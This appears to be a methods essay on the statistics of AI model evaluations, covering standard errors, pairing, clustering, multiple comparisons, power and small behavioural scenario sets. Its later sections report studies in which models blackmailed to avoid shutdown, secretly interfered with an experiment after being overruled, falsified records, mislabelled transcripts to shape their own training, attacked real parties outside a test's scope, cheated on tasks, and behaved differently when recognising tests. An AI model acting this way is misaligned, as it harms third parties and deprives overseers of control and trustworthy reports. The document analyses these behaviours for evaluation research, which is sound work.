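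Evaluators are tempted to read transcripts only when a score surprises them. Suppose model A scores lower than expected. The evaluator reads its failures, finds that the harness mishandled some tool calls, and fixes the fault. The evaluator doesn't read model B's transcripts because its score seemed about right, although a different fault lowered that score by just as much. The corrections are genuine, but they favour A and pull the results towards what the evaluator expected.

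The reading plan should therefore be the same for every model and should cover ordinary successes and failures as well as refusals and errors. Successes need reading because some may come from cheating, and failures because the grader may have rejected a valid solution, as happened to Claude Opus 4.5 on the flight-booking item. The sample has to be reasonably large, because if 5 per cent of a model's successes come from cheating, reading 20 of them at random gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one case, and reading 60 gives 95 per cent.

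Reviewers may be able to see more of some models' reasoning than others'. For its evaluation of Sol, METR could read the model's raw reasoning, where an intention to cheat may be written out. Other developers may provide only a summary. A higher rate of detected cheating can then mean that a model cheats more or that its reviewers saw more. To compare the rates, an evaluator should have reviewers judge every model from the tool calls and outputs alone, and report separately what the reasoning added. The same caution applies to signs that a model has recognised the test, which also appear mainly in the reasoning.

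A fault found in one model's transcripts has to be corrected for every model. The evaluator can use Terminal-Bench's version numbering to decide what to redo. A change to the tasks, tools or resources raises the first number and requires rerunning the trials. A change to the grader raises the second and requires regrading the stored outputs, while a change to the documentation raises only the third and leaves the results usable. If the intrusion test's grader had rejected correct flags that ended in a space, the evaluator could regrade all 2,000 stored trials in minutes. An error in a task's instructions would require rerunning that task on all four models.

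## Testing whether the differences exceed chance

Chance can produce a gap between equally good models even when every model runs under the planned conditions and the grader applies one rule to all outputs. Outputs vary from trial to trial, and the test contains only some of the items its author could have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts the standard statistics of experiments to this problem, and most of the formulas below follow that paper.

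### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Suppose models A and B answer the same 200 questions once each. A gets 150 right (75 per cent) and B gets 136 right (68 per cent). This gap of 7 percentage points is the same as the gap between first and last place in the four-model example.

The *standard error* estimates how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with new questions of the same kind. When each item scores 0 or 1, a score of p on n items has a standard error of

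SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

This gives 3.1 percentage points for A and 3.3 for B. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items. If items can earn partial credit, the sample variance of the item scores replaces p(1 − p).

A 95 per cent *confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. A's interval is 69.0 to 81.0 and B's is 61.5 to 74.5. If the test were repeated many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true average on such questions.

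The gap between the models has its own standard error. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, it would be

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²),

or 4.5 points here. The interval for A's lead is then −1.8 to 15.8 points, which includes zero. The corresponding *p-value* is about 0.12, meaning that two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large in about 12 of every 100 such tests. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this lead is not.

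That calculation is right when the models answered different questions, or when a reader has only their total scores. Here it doesn't account for both models having answered the same questions.

### Pairing the results item by item

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 123 | 27 |
| **A wrong** | 13 | 37 |

The models' results differ on 40 questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect about 82 differences. The number is lower because the models tend to get the same questions wrong, so an unusually hard selection of questions lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them.

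A paired analysis takes advantage of this by working with the *paired difference* on each item, dᵢ, which is A's score minus B's. In this example, it is 1 on 27 items, −1 on 13 and 0 on the other 160. If d̄ is the average difference, then

SE_paired = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))).

The standard error is 3.1 points instead of 4.5. A's lead is still 7 points, but its interval is now 0.9 to 13.1, and p is about 0.03. The lead has become significant with no extra answers because the evaluator kept the results for each item.

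McNemar's exact test uses only the 40 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour B as A. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 13 would then occur about 4 per cent of the time, so p is 0.04. If one of A's 27 questions had gone to B instead, p would have been 0.08. The evidence for a difference is weak whether p falls just below the 0.05 threshold or just above it.

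Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, as it is in this example. Readers who lack the item-level results, as they often do, can therefore calculate √(p(1 − p) / n) from a published score and be sceptical of any gap smaller than twice that. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness, so this approximation may not hold for behavioural tests.

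The example also shows why overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal. The intervals for A and B overlap between 69.0 and 74.5, yet the difference is significant in the paired test. The intervals would separate only if the gap exceeded 12.5 points, but a gap of 8.8 points is enough for significance in the unpaired test and 6.1 in the paired test. Some researchers draw narrower intervals to compensate. In simulations of ecological data, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking 84 per cent intervals for overlap came closest to an ordinary test at the 0.05 level. This method still ignores pairing, so it is better to publish an interval for the difference itself.

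### Repeated trials are not new items

In the intrusion test, each model attempts each of 100 tasks five times. Using n = 500 in the formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points for a score of 75 per cent, which is too small. If a task depends on a technique the model hasn't learned, the model will probably fail all five attempts, and the last four add almost no information about how it does on other tasks.

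The five trials form a *cluster*, a group of results that resemble one another because they share a source. Questions about the same passage also form a cluster, as do translations of one question. Kaplan's behavioural tests include six wordings of each question, and he treats the question, not the wording, as the independent unit.

Miller's clustered standard error allows for the resemblance. For a paired comparison, it is

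SE_clustered = (1/n) √(Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄))²),

where n counts all the results and c stands for a cluster. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If the results in a cluster all deviate in the same direction, their total is large and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the answer is close to the ordinary one. When every item has the same number of trials, the evaluator can get practically the same answer by averaging the trials of each item and treating the 100 averages as the data.

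The correction can be large. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed.

The cluster should be the largest group of items that share a source. If the 100 intrusion tasks ran on 25 simulated networks, each network would be a cluster, because a model that misreads a network may fail every task on it. *PerfArena* (2026), which compares 13 models on the performance of their code, has them solve each problem in several programming languages. It estimates uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which draws thousands of random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the gap between models varies across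 samples. Each sample draws all of a problem's solutions together, which keeps the clusters intact. With few clusters, both methods become unreliable and usually understate the error.

### What more trials can and can't reduce

Extra trials still have value, because they reduce one of the two kinds of chance. If each model makes K trials at each of n items, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n).

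Here σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's results vary between trials of the same item, and ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from item to item. More trials per item shrink the σ² terms, but only more items shrink the ω² term.

The table uses invented but plausible values for the intrusion test, with ω² = 0.06 and both σ² terms equal to 0.08.

| Items | Trials per item | Trials per model | Standard error of the gap |
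|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.1 points |

Going from 5 trials per item to 50 requires ten times as many trials and improves precision by half a point, while doubling the number of items requires only twice as many and improves it by almost a full point. For a fixed total number of trials, new items always give at least as much precision as repeats. But someone has to build each new intrusion task, while repeating an existing one takes only computing time.

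Wang found that in paired comparisons, variation between a model's answers to the same question usually exceeds variation between questions, which makes the first few extra answers per question worthwhile. In his example, a model gets half of HumanEval's 164 programming questions right. With one answer per question and no pairing, a gap must reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

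Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between trials instead of running more of them. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn that variation into variation between items, which extra trials can't reduce. A model that answers a true-or-false question correctly 60 per cent of the time at normal temperature will always get it right at zero, and one at 40 per cent will always get it wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between items.

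### These items or all items like them

ω² belongs in the calculation only if the claim extends beyond the items in the test to all items like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls accuracy on the test items benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on all such items generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so only the variation between trials counts.

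In the intrusion test with five trials per task, leaving out ω² reduces the standard error of the gap from 3.0 points to 1.8. If one model leads another by 5 points, the interval for its lead on these 100 tasks is 1.5 to 8.5 points, which excludes zero. The interval for such tasks in general is −0.9 to 10.9 points, which includes zero. *New Report*, NIST's official summary of the publication, notes that some pairs of real models may likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

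The preregistered claim for the intrusion test concerns "these 100 tasks", so the smaller error applies. A 3-point lead would still not be significant, with an interval of −0.5 to 6.5. This narrower claim requires at least two trials per task, because a single trial can't show how much a model's results vary on the same task.

Most buyers want to know how a model will do on their own tasks, so generalised accuracy is usually the more useful measure. Estimating it requires treating the test items as a random sample from a wider population, which they rarely are. The interval accounts for chance variation in which items were drawn, but not for systematic differences between the test's tasks and the buyers' own.

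### Comparing more than two models

Comparing every pair of K models takes K(K − 1)/2 tests, so four models need six. Each additional test at the 0.05 level raises the chance of finding at least one false difference. In the August preprint *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated 2,000 comparisons of four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs without correction produced at least one statistically significant difference in 19 per cent of the simulated comparisons.

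He recommends starting with one overall test of whether the models differ at all. A repeated-measures analysis of variance splits the variation in the scores into a part due to the models, a part due to the questions and a remainder, then checks whether the models' part is larger than the remainder would lead us to expect. In the simulation, this test gave a false alarm 5.2 per cent of the time, about as often as it should.

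A significant overall test doesn't identify which models differ, and tests of the individual pairs still need their own correction for multiple comparisons. If one of the four models is very weak, the overall test will be significant even if the other three are equal, and uncorrected tests of the three pairs among them can still give false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for six pairs p must be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. In the 200-question example, A's lead over B had a p-value of 0.03, so it doesn't meet the corrected threshold if A and B are one of six pairs tested. The threshold is stricter because chance is more likely to produce a lead of this size among six comparisons than in one. If the plan had named A against B as the one main comparison, the threshold would have stayed at 0.05.

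Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. A's lead would pass only if the other five pairs had all passed first. Tukey's test is designed for comparing all pairs and works best when every model has answered every item and the items are unrelated. If items are clustered or results are incomplete, Tukey's test is approximate and Holm's method is safer.

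Mandujano Reyes also analysed real results from six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their scores ranged from 23.8 to 29.1 per cent. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly before correction and 3 after. One of those three was borderline, since a second defensible method gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cut-off of 0.0033. He deliberately chose models with similar scores, so the proportion of significant differences is weak evidence about comparisons in general.

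Even a large benchmark can also leave neighbours in a ranking unresolved. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that runs these significance tests on a table of item-level results. Its demonstration uses published MMLU scores for nine models from 2024 or earlier and corrects for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant, even though MMLU has 14,042 questions. The 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been significant without the correction, with a p-value of about 0.03.

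Chandrahas had only total scores, so he used an unpaired test. He argues that paired results could only reduce the number of unresolved gaps. This is likely if the questions are independent, but correcting for clusters of related questions could raise the number again.

Frontier models can be easier to tell apart. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on up to 160 accounting tasks, and 34 of the 36 pairs differed significantly after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This method limits the expected share of false claims among those that pass, so at a 5 per cent rate, one or two of the 34 claims could be false. That is acceptable for an overview of many models, but a headline claim about two of them needs Holm's stricter method, which limits the chance of making any false claim.

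An evaluator who only wants to know how new models compare with an existing one can run fewer tests. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares each model with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview using Dunnett's test, which corrects for multiple comparisons with a single baseline. With 9 models, this takes 8 comparisons instead of 36, so the correction is milder.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the evaluator looked at, including those left out of the report. Trying three effort levels and two scoring rules, for example, multiplies the number of tests. Luck also inflates the top score in a ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) reports an inflation of 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified.

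### Simple formulas or statistical models

Everything so far needs little more than averages and variances. Keller and colleagues instead recommend generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every item together. In its simplest form, such a model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ_m − b_i,

where P is the chance that model m succeeds on item i, θ_m is the model's ability, and b_i is the item's difficulty. The analysis treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution, which lets it make statements about items outside the test.

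Keller and colleagues applied this approach to 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST, the estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but the analysis showed a difference that these averages hide. Results on the task with word problems about tables varied less between trials and more between questions than results on the task that asks whether arguments are logically valid. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore write new questions for the table task, but could gain more from extra trials on the logic task.

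Mixed models are also useful when the data have gaps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) combines 29,923 results from 54 models, 13 harnesses and 9 tests, but not every model ran in every harness. A simple average would favour models that happened to run in the better harnesses. A mixed model can estimate the effects of models and harnesses separately, and can also estimate how well a particular model suits a particular harness.

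The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. The simple formula above assumes that an item is equally hard for every model, apart from differences in overall ability. That assumption fails if one model's safety filter blocks certain topics. If each model attempts each item more than once, the analysis also needs a term for each combination of model and item. Without it, the software treats five trials by one model on one item as nearly independent evidence, which makes the intervals too narrow.

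Such mistakes are easy to miss. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a mixed model that accounted for each question's subject but not for the question itself. The software reported no problem, but the standard error of the gaps was 1.57 points, almost as large as without pairing. Adding a term for the question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the simple paired formula.

When every model attempted every item, the paired difference with clustered standard errors is a better headline result than a mixed model's estimate, because it requires few assumptions and a reader with the item-level data can check it in a spreadsheet. A mixed model is worth adding when results are missing, when several factors vary at once, or when the evaluator wants to study the items themselves. If the two methods disagree about a difference, the report should give both results.

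### How many items a comparison needs

An evaluator can calculate before the run how small a gap the test could detect. *Power* is the probability that the test finds a significant difference when a true gap of a given size exists, and 80 per cent is the usual target. The number of items needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where δ is the smallest gap worth detecting and v is the variance of the paired difference on one item. The 1.96 sets the bar for significance at the 0.05 level. The 0.84 places the true gap far enough above that bar for 80 per cent of tests to clear it.

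With one trial per item, v equals the share of items on which the models disagree, minus δ². If two models disagree on 20 per cent of items and the evaluator wants to detect a gap δ of 3 points, then v = 0.20 − 0.03² = 0.1991, and n is about 1,740 items. The table gives n for other cases.

| Gap to detect | Models disagree on 10% of items | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
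| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 7 points | 150 | 310 | 470 |

These numbers are for a single comparison. The evaluator needs about 2,700 items instead of 1,740 to detect a 3-point gap in any one of six pairs with the significance threshold lowered to 0.008. The evaluator can estimate the disagreement rate from a pilot run or from published item-level results for similar models.

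The 200-question test in the example was too small by this standard. If A's true lead is 7 points, a test of that size has only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting it. When small tests detect a difference, they tend to exaggerate it, because results are more likely to pass the threshold when chance has enlarged the difference.

Miller concludes from a similar calculation that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. His example needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap, but it contains an arithmetic error. Under his assumptions, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9, which reduces the number to about 730. His advice is still reasonable, because models can disagree often enough in practice that a test needs far more questions than either figure.

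Few agent tests have that many tasks. With 100 tasks and five trials each, the intrusion test has 80 per cent power only for gaps of about 8.5 points or more in generalised accuracy. The evaluator therefore knows before spending any money that the test is unlikely to separate models that are 2 or 3 points apart. If a claim about these 100 tasks is enough, five trials per task can detect a gap of about 5 points, and 14 trials can detect one of 3 points. These formulas are unreliable for very small sets of items and for events that never occur, which need other kinds of interval.

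### Showing that two models are alike

A non-significant difference can't establish that a cheap model is as good as an expensive one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that it may mean there is no meaningful difference, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. *APEX-Accounting* found no significant difference between Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were 1.2 points apart. The interval for the difference ran from −2.9 to 5.1 points, so the results are compatible with a lead of about 5 points for Muse Spark or nearly 3 for Sol.

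An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter, since no test can show that a difference is exactly zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting this limit beforehand, based on the smallest difference of interest. In studies of back pain, for example, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a limit of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because patients say they feel slightly better at that point. A buyer might decide that a cheaper model is good enough if its score is within 3 points of the expensive one's.

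The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a lead of 3 points or more for the first model, and the other does the same for the second. If both leads are ruled out at the 0.05 level, the models are equivalent within 3 points. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap (the estimate ± 1.645 standard errors) lies between −3 and 3.

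The test on 200 questions could not have shown that the models were within 3 points of each other, because its paired standard error was 3.1 points. Even if the models had scored the same, the 90 per cent interval would have run from about −5 to 5. If two equally good models disagree on 20 per cent of items, a test needs about 1,900 items to show with 80 per cent power that they are within 3 points of each other. Detecting a 3-point gap with the same power takes slightly fewer.

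With enough items, a difference can be both statistically significant and too small to matter. Suppose the same two models answer 10,000 questions and one leads by 1 point. The 95 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.9 points, so the lead is probably real. The 90 per cent interval is 0.3 to 1.7, well within the 3-point limit, so the buyer can choose the cheaper model.

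## What a small set of scenarios can show

A close comparison of capabilities can need 1,000 items or more, but a behavioural test may have fewer than ten scenarios. Each scenario is a fictional situation, such as a company with staff, files and a dispute. Evaluators tend to run a few scenarios many times because writing a new one takes far more work than repeating an old one.

Repeating a scenario helps to catch rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of trials, 20 trials have only a one-in-three chance of catching it, while 100 trials have an 87 per cent chance. But extra trials only give a more exact rate for the same scenario. According to *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), alignment evaluations have to determine whether models actually will misbehave. That includes situations for which nobody has written a scenario.

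### Eight scenarios with fifty trials each

Suppose an evaluator runs model A 50 times in each of eight scenarios, and the model's sabotage rates in those scenarios are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 50 and 100 per cent. The average is 20 per cent.

If the evaluator treats the 400 trials as independent, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 points, and the 95 per cent interval is 16 to 24 per cent. If the evaluator instead treats the eight rates as the data, their standard deviation is 36.6 points and the standard error is 36.6/√8, or 13 points. With only eight values, the multiplier of 1.96 is too small, and Student's t distribution gives 2.36 instead. The interval, cut off at zero, is then roughly 0 to 51 per cent.

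The wide interval applies to all scenarios of this kind, provided the eight are a random sample of them. The narrow interval would apply to the same population if each of the 400 trials had used a different scenario. It is slightly too wide for the average over these eight scenarios alone, where the interval should be about 18 to 22 per cent because results varied between trials in only two scenarios. NIST makes the same distinction for capabilities, between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy.

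Dividing 0.2 × 0.8 by the square of the larger standard error gives 9.5, so the 400 trials provide about as much evidence about other scenarios as 10 independent observations would. Running each scenario 500 times instead of 50 would leave the standard error at about 13 points, but spreading the original 400 trials over 80 scenarios, with five trials each, would reduce it to about 4 points.

Neither interval accounts for the evaluator picking scenarios because they produced sabotage. If the eight came from 80 drafts and the other 72 produced no sabotage, the rate over all the drafts is 2 per cent, not 20, and a reader could not work this out from the eight results alone.

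A comparison of two models has the same problem. Suppose model B commits sabotage in 20 per cent of trials in the seventh scenario, 60 per cent in the eighth and none in the rest, for an average of 10 per cent. The evaluator can report with confidence that A's rate is higher than B's in the last two scenarios, because the differences are far larger than chance would explain. But A's average lead of 10 points has an interval of −3 to 23 across scenarios of this kind. The models differ in only three scenarios, and if they were equally prone to sabotage, all three differences would be in the same direction a quarter of the time. A test that used only the direction of the differences would need at least six scenarios to differ, all in the same direction, for p to fall below 0.05.

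### When the behaviour never appears

If a model misbehaves at a true rate of r, the chance of seeing no case in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 trials of one scenario, r is about 6 per cent. For large n, 3/n is a good shortcut.

If a model commits no sabotage in 50 trials of each of eight scenarios, up to about 31 per cent of such scenarios could still trigger sabotage, even if the evaluator drew the eight at random. This limit comes from setting n in the formula to 8, the number of scenarios. Setting it to 400, the number of trials, gives 0.7 per cent, which is far too low for scenarios in general. The 31 per cent limit covers only scenarios that trigger sabotage often enough to show up in 50 trials. A scenario that triggers it 1 per cent of the time would produce no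 case in about 60 per cent of 50-trial tests.

Low rates matter when a model has many users. A rate of one case in 1,000 sessions would produce 1,000 cases in a million sessions, and lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials in a single scenario. Kaplan wants studies that find no change in a model's behaviour to state how large a change they could have missed. A report of zero cases should likewise state how high a rate it could have missed.

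### Intervals for small samples

When no case occurs, the usual formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width, even though 50 trials without a case cannot prove that the behaviour never happens. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. With few observations, or a rate near 0 or 100 per cent, the real distribution is lopsided and the estimate of its spread is poor.

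Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of results with known true rates and between 3 and 100 items. Even with 100 items, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

For simple yes-or-no results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every rate under which the observed result would not be surprising, calculating the spread separately for each rate. The Bayesian interval assumes that, before any trials, all rates are equally likely. After k cases in n trials, the rate has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95 per cent of it. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least the stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

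| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 7% | 0 to 7% | 0 to 7% |
| 0 of 8 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 32% | 0 to 34% | 0 to 37% |
| 1 of 8 | −10 to 35% | 2 to 47% | 3 to 48% | 0 to 53% |
| 3 of 8 | 4 to 71% | 14 to 69% | 14 to 70% | 9 to 76% |

The upper limits for zero cases are a little higher than the 6 and 31 per cent above because these intervals allow for error at both ends. Using Wilson or Bayesian intervals makes little difference here. The bottom row applies to model A, which committed sabotage in three of the eight scenarios.

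All four methods assume independent observations. They suit the trials of one scenario, or a set of scenarios counted once each, but not 400 trials pooled across scenarios. For pooled data, Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian model in which every scenario has its own rate. In their simulations of clustered data, it was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. The main simulations favoured this model because they drew the true rates from the distribution it assumes. With other distributions, it generally still did no worse than the usual formula.

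### How selection and wording move the rates

In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", some models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up with new scenarios, run in Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, Petri, in which one model acts as an auditor and simulates a situation for the model under test. The researchers thought of situations in which a failure would be harmful, ran them, and kept revising them after reading the transcripts. Once they had a compelling case, they stopped changing the scenario, ran it 20 times on each model and had GPT-5.5 classify the transcripts.

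In one scenario, a model working at an AI company has objected to an experiment and been overruled. In another, a company founder wants help hiding a payment to himself. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Falsified company records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
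| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Gemini did worse than GPT-5.5 in the experiment scenario and better in the fraud scenario. More trials of either scenario could not have shown how the models compare in the other, partly because one tests whether a model defies an instruction and the other tests whether it obeys a harmful one.

Gemini also hid its interference in 11 of its 19 cases, while the other eleven models did so once in 220 runs between them. That difference is far too large to be chance, but smaller ones may not be. For example, Kimi K2.6 interfered openly in 10 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.19 for that difference. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs show that a behaviour recurs but are "not enough to rank models by rate".

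They also warn that their search was biased, because they developed the experiment scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario that would make it misbehave. This is hard to correct for because the bias doesn't always work against the model used for development. For example, they did much of the work on the fraud scenario against Opus 4.5, but it falsified records in only 2 of 20 runs.

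Their most controlled experiment shows how much one sentence in a prompt can change a model's answers. Models had to label 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, and "non-compliant" was always the right answer. When the prompt stated that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would help to train future models not to refuse in this way, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 calls. When the prompt attached that consequence to the "compliant" label instead, the rate fell to 16.7 per cent, and with neither sentence it was 27.8 per cent. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced the original 85.6 per cent to 6.7 per cent, although the model then returned no valid label in most calls.

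Mythos Preview's 86 per cent mislabelling rate therefore applies to only one prompt. The change in that rate between prompts is better evidence, because the model and the transcripts stayed the same. Comparisons between companies are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to defend on moral grounds. The rates of 1 to 14 per cent for four other companies' models don't show that those models would label fairly when different values were at stake.

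An evaluator can write several wordings of every scenario in advance, run them all on every model and report the range. Wordings of the same scenario form a cluster and don't count as extra scenarios. To deal with selection, the evaluator can separate the search from the measurement, as Kaplan did. After a preliminary run, he chose the two kinds of behaviour that had shifted most clearly, wrote new questions about them and reported only the results on the new questions. For scenarios, someone who hasn't seen the results could write a new set from a description of the situation that caused trouble, and the evaluator would keep them all, including those in which nothing happens.

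### AISI's runs of July 2026

In the best-known recent case, a capability test, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks on which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people and organisations. The run counts for the five other models and the count of nine affected Mythos 5 runs come from subtracting figures in the report.

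| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Comparing 17 actions with 2 exaggerates the evidence, because one run can contain several connected actions. At least one such action occurred in 21 per cent of runs for Mythos 5 (Wilson interval about 11 to 35 per cent) and 3 per cent for Sol (about 1 to 15 per cent). Fisher's test on the runs gives a p-value of about 0.02.

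Even that calculation assumes the runs were independent, which they were not. AISI traces the actions mainly to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. A mistake in the task prompt also led agents in some runs to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. If those runs were spread unevenly across the models, they would distort the comparison further.

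The five other models averaged about nine runs each and produced no cases. Zero cases in nine runs is compatible with a rate of up to 28 per cent, so this result is weak evidence that they would behave better.

AISI makes no claim about rates. It describes a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The transcripts are enough to support its conclusion that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new".

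Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Because the replays are many trials of one scenario, they show that the models differ at that point, but not how often a model would reach it.

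### A hundred scenarios in Petri

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) examined whether the July behaviour was an isolated case. They used an automated pipeline to write 100 scenarios, each of which gives the model a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They ran eight models in simulation, using Petri with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor, and recorded how often each model tried to attack a party outside the exercise.

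| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
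| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

This many scenarios is enough to establish large differences. Even if each scenario counts as a single observation, the intervals for Mythos 5 (about 50 to 69 per cent) and Astra (about 24 to 42 per cent) do not overlap. The rates for Opus 4.8 and Sol are too close to tell apart, and Opus 4.8 often ran out of context, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs. Two models never attacked, but their true rates could be as high as about 3 per cent in such scenarios. Their results also aren't equivalent, since GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles and might attack in a scenario that made attacking easier.

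The 100 scenarios are less varied than their number suggests, because one pipeline generated them all, modelled on a single incident. In replications of the incident itself, where the attack was already under way when the model took over, every model tested except Opus 5.5 continued the attack at least some of the time. GPT-5.5 was one of the models that continued, so it would look dangerous in a study of that scenario alone, even though it looks harmless in the other 100.

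Instructions mattered in the replications too. Mythos 5 attacked in every observed trial, even after the researchers added 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they also added an explicit order not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Petri results depend on the scenarios, the auditor model and the version of the tool. Järviniemi and colleagues used an internal version for the replications, while Anthropic publishes its own version. Changing the auditor or the version counts as a change of harness.

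### When models recognise the test

A model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being evaluated, and some models recognise this far more often than others. Suppose two models misbehave in 30 per cent of the scenarios they take for real and in none of those they recognise as tests. If model A recognises 10 per cent of the scenarios as tests and model B recognises 80 per cent, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 27 and 6 per cent. B would look much safer, although the two would behave identically in real use.

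Järviniemi and colleagues found differences on this scale. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 60 per cent to almost zero comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

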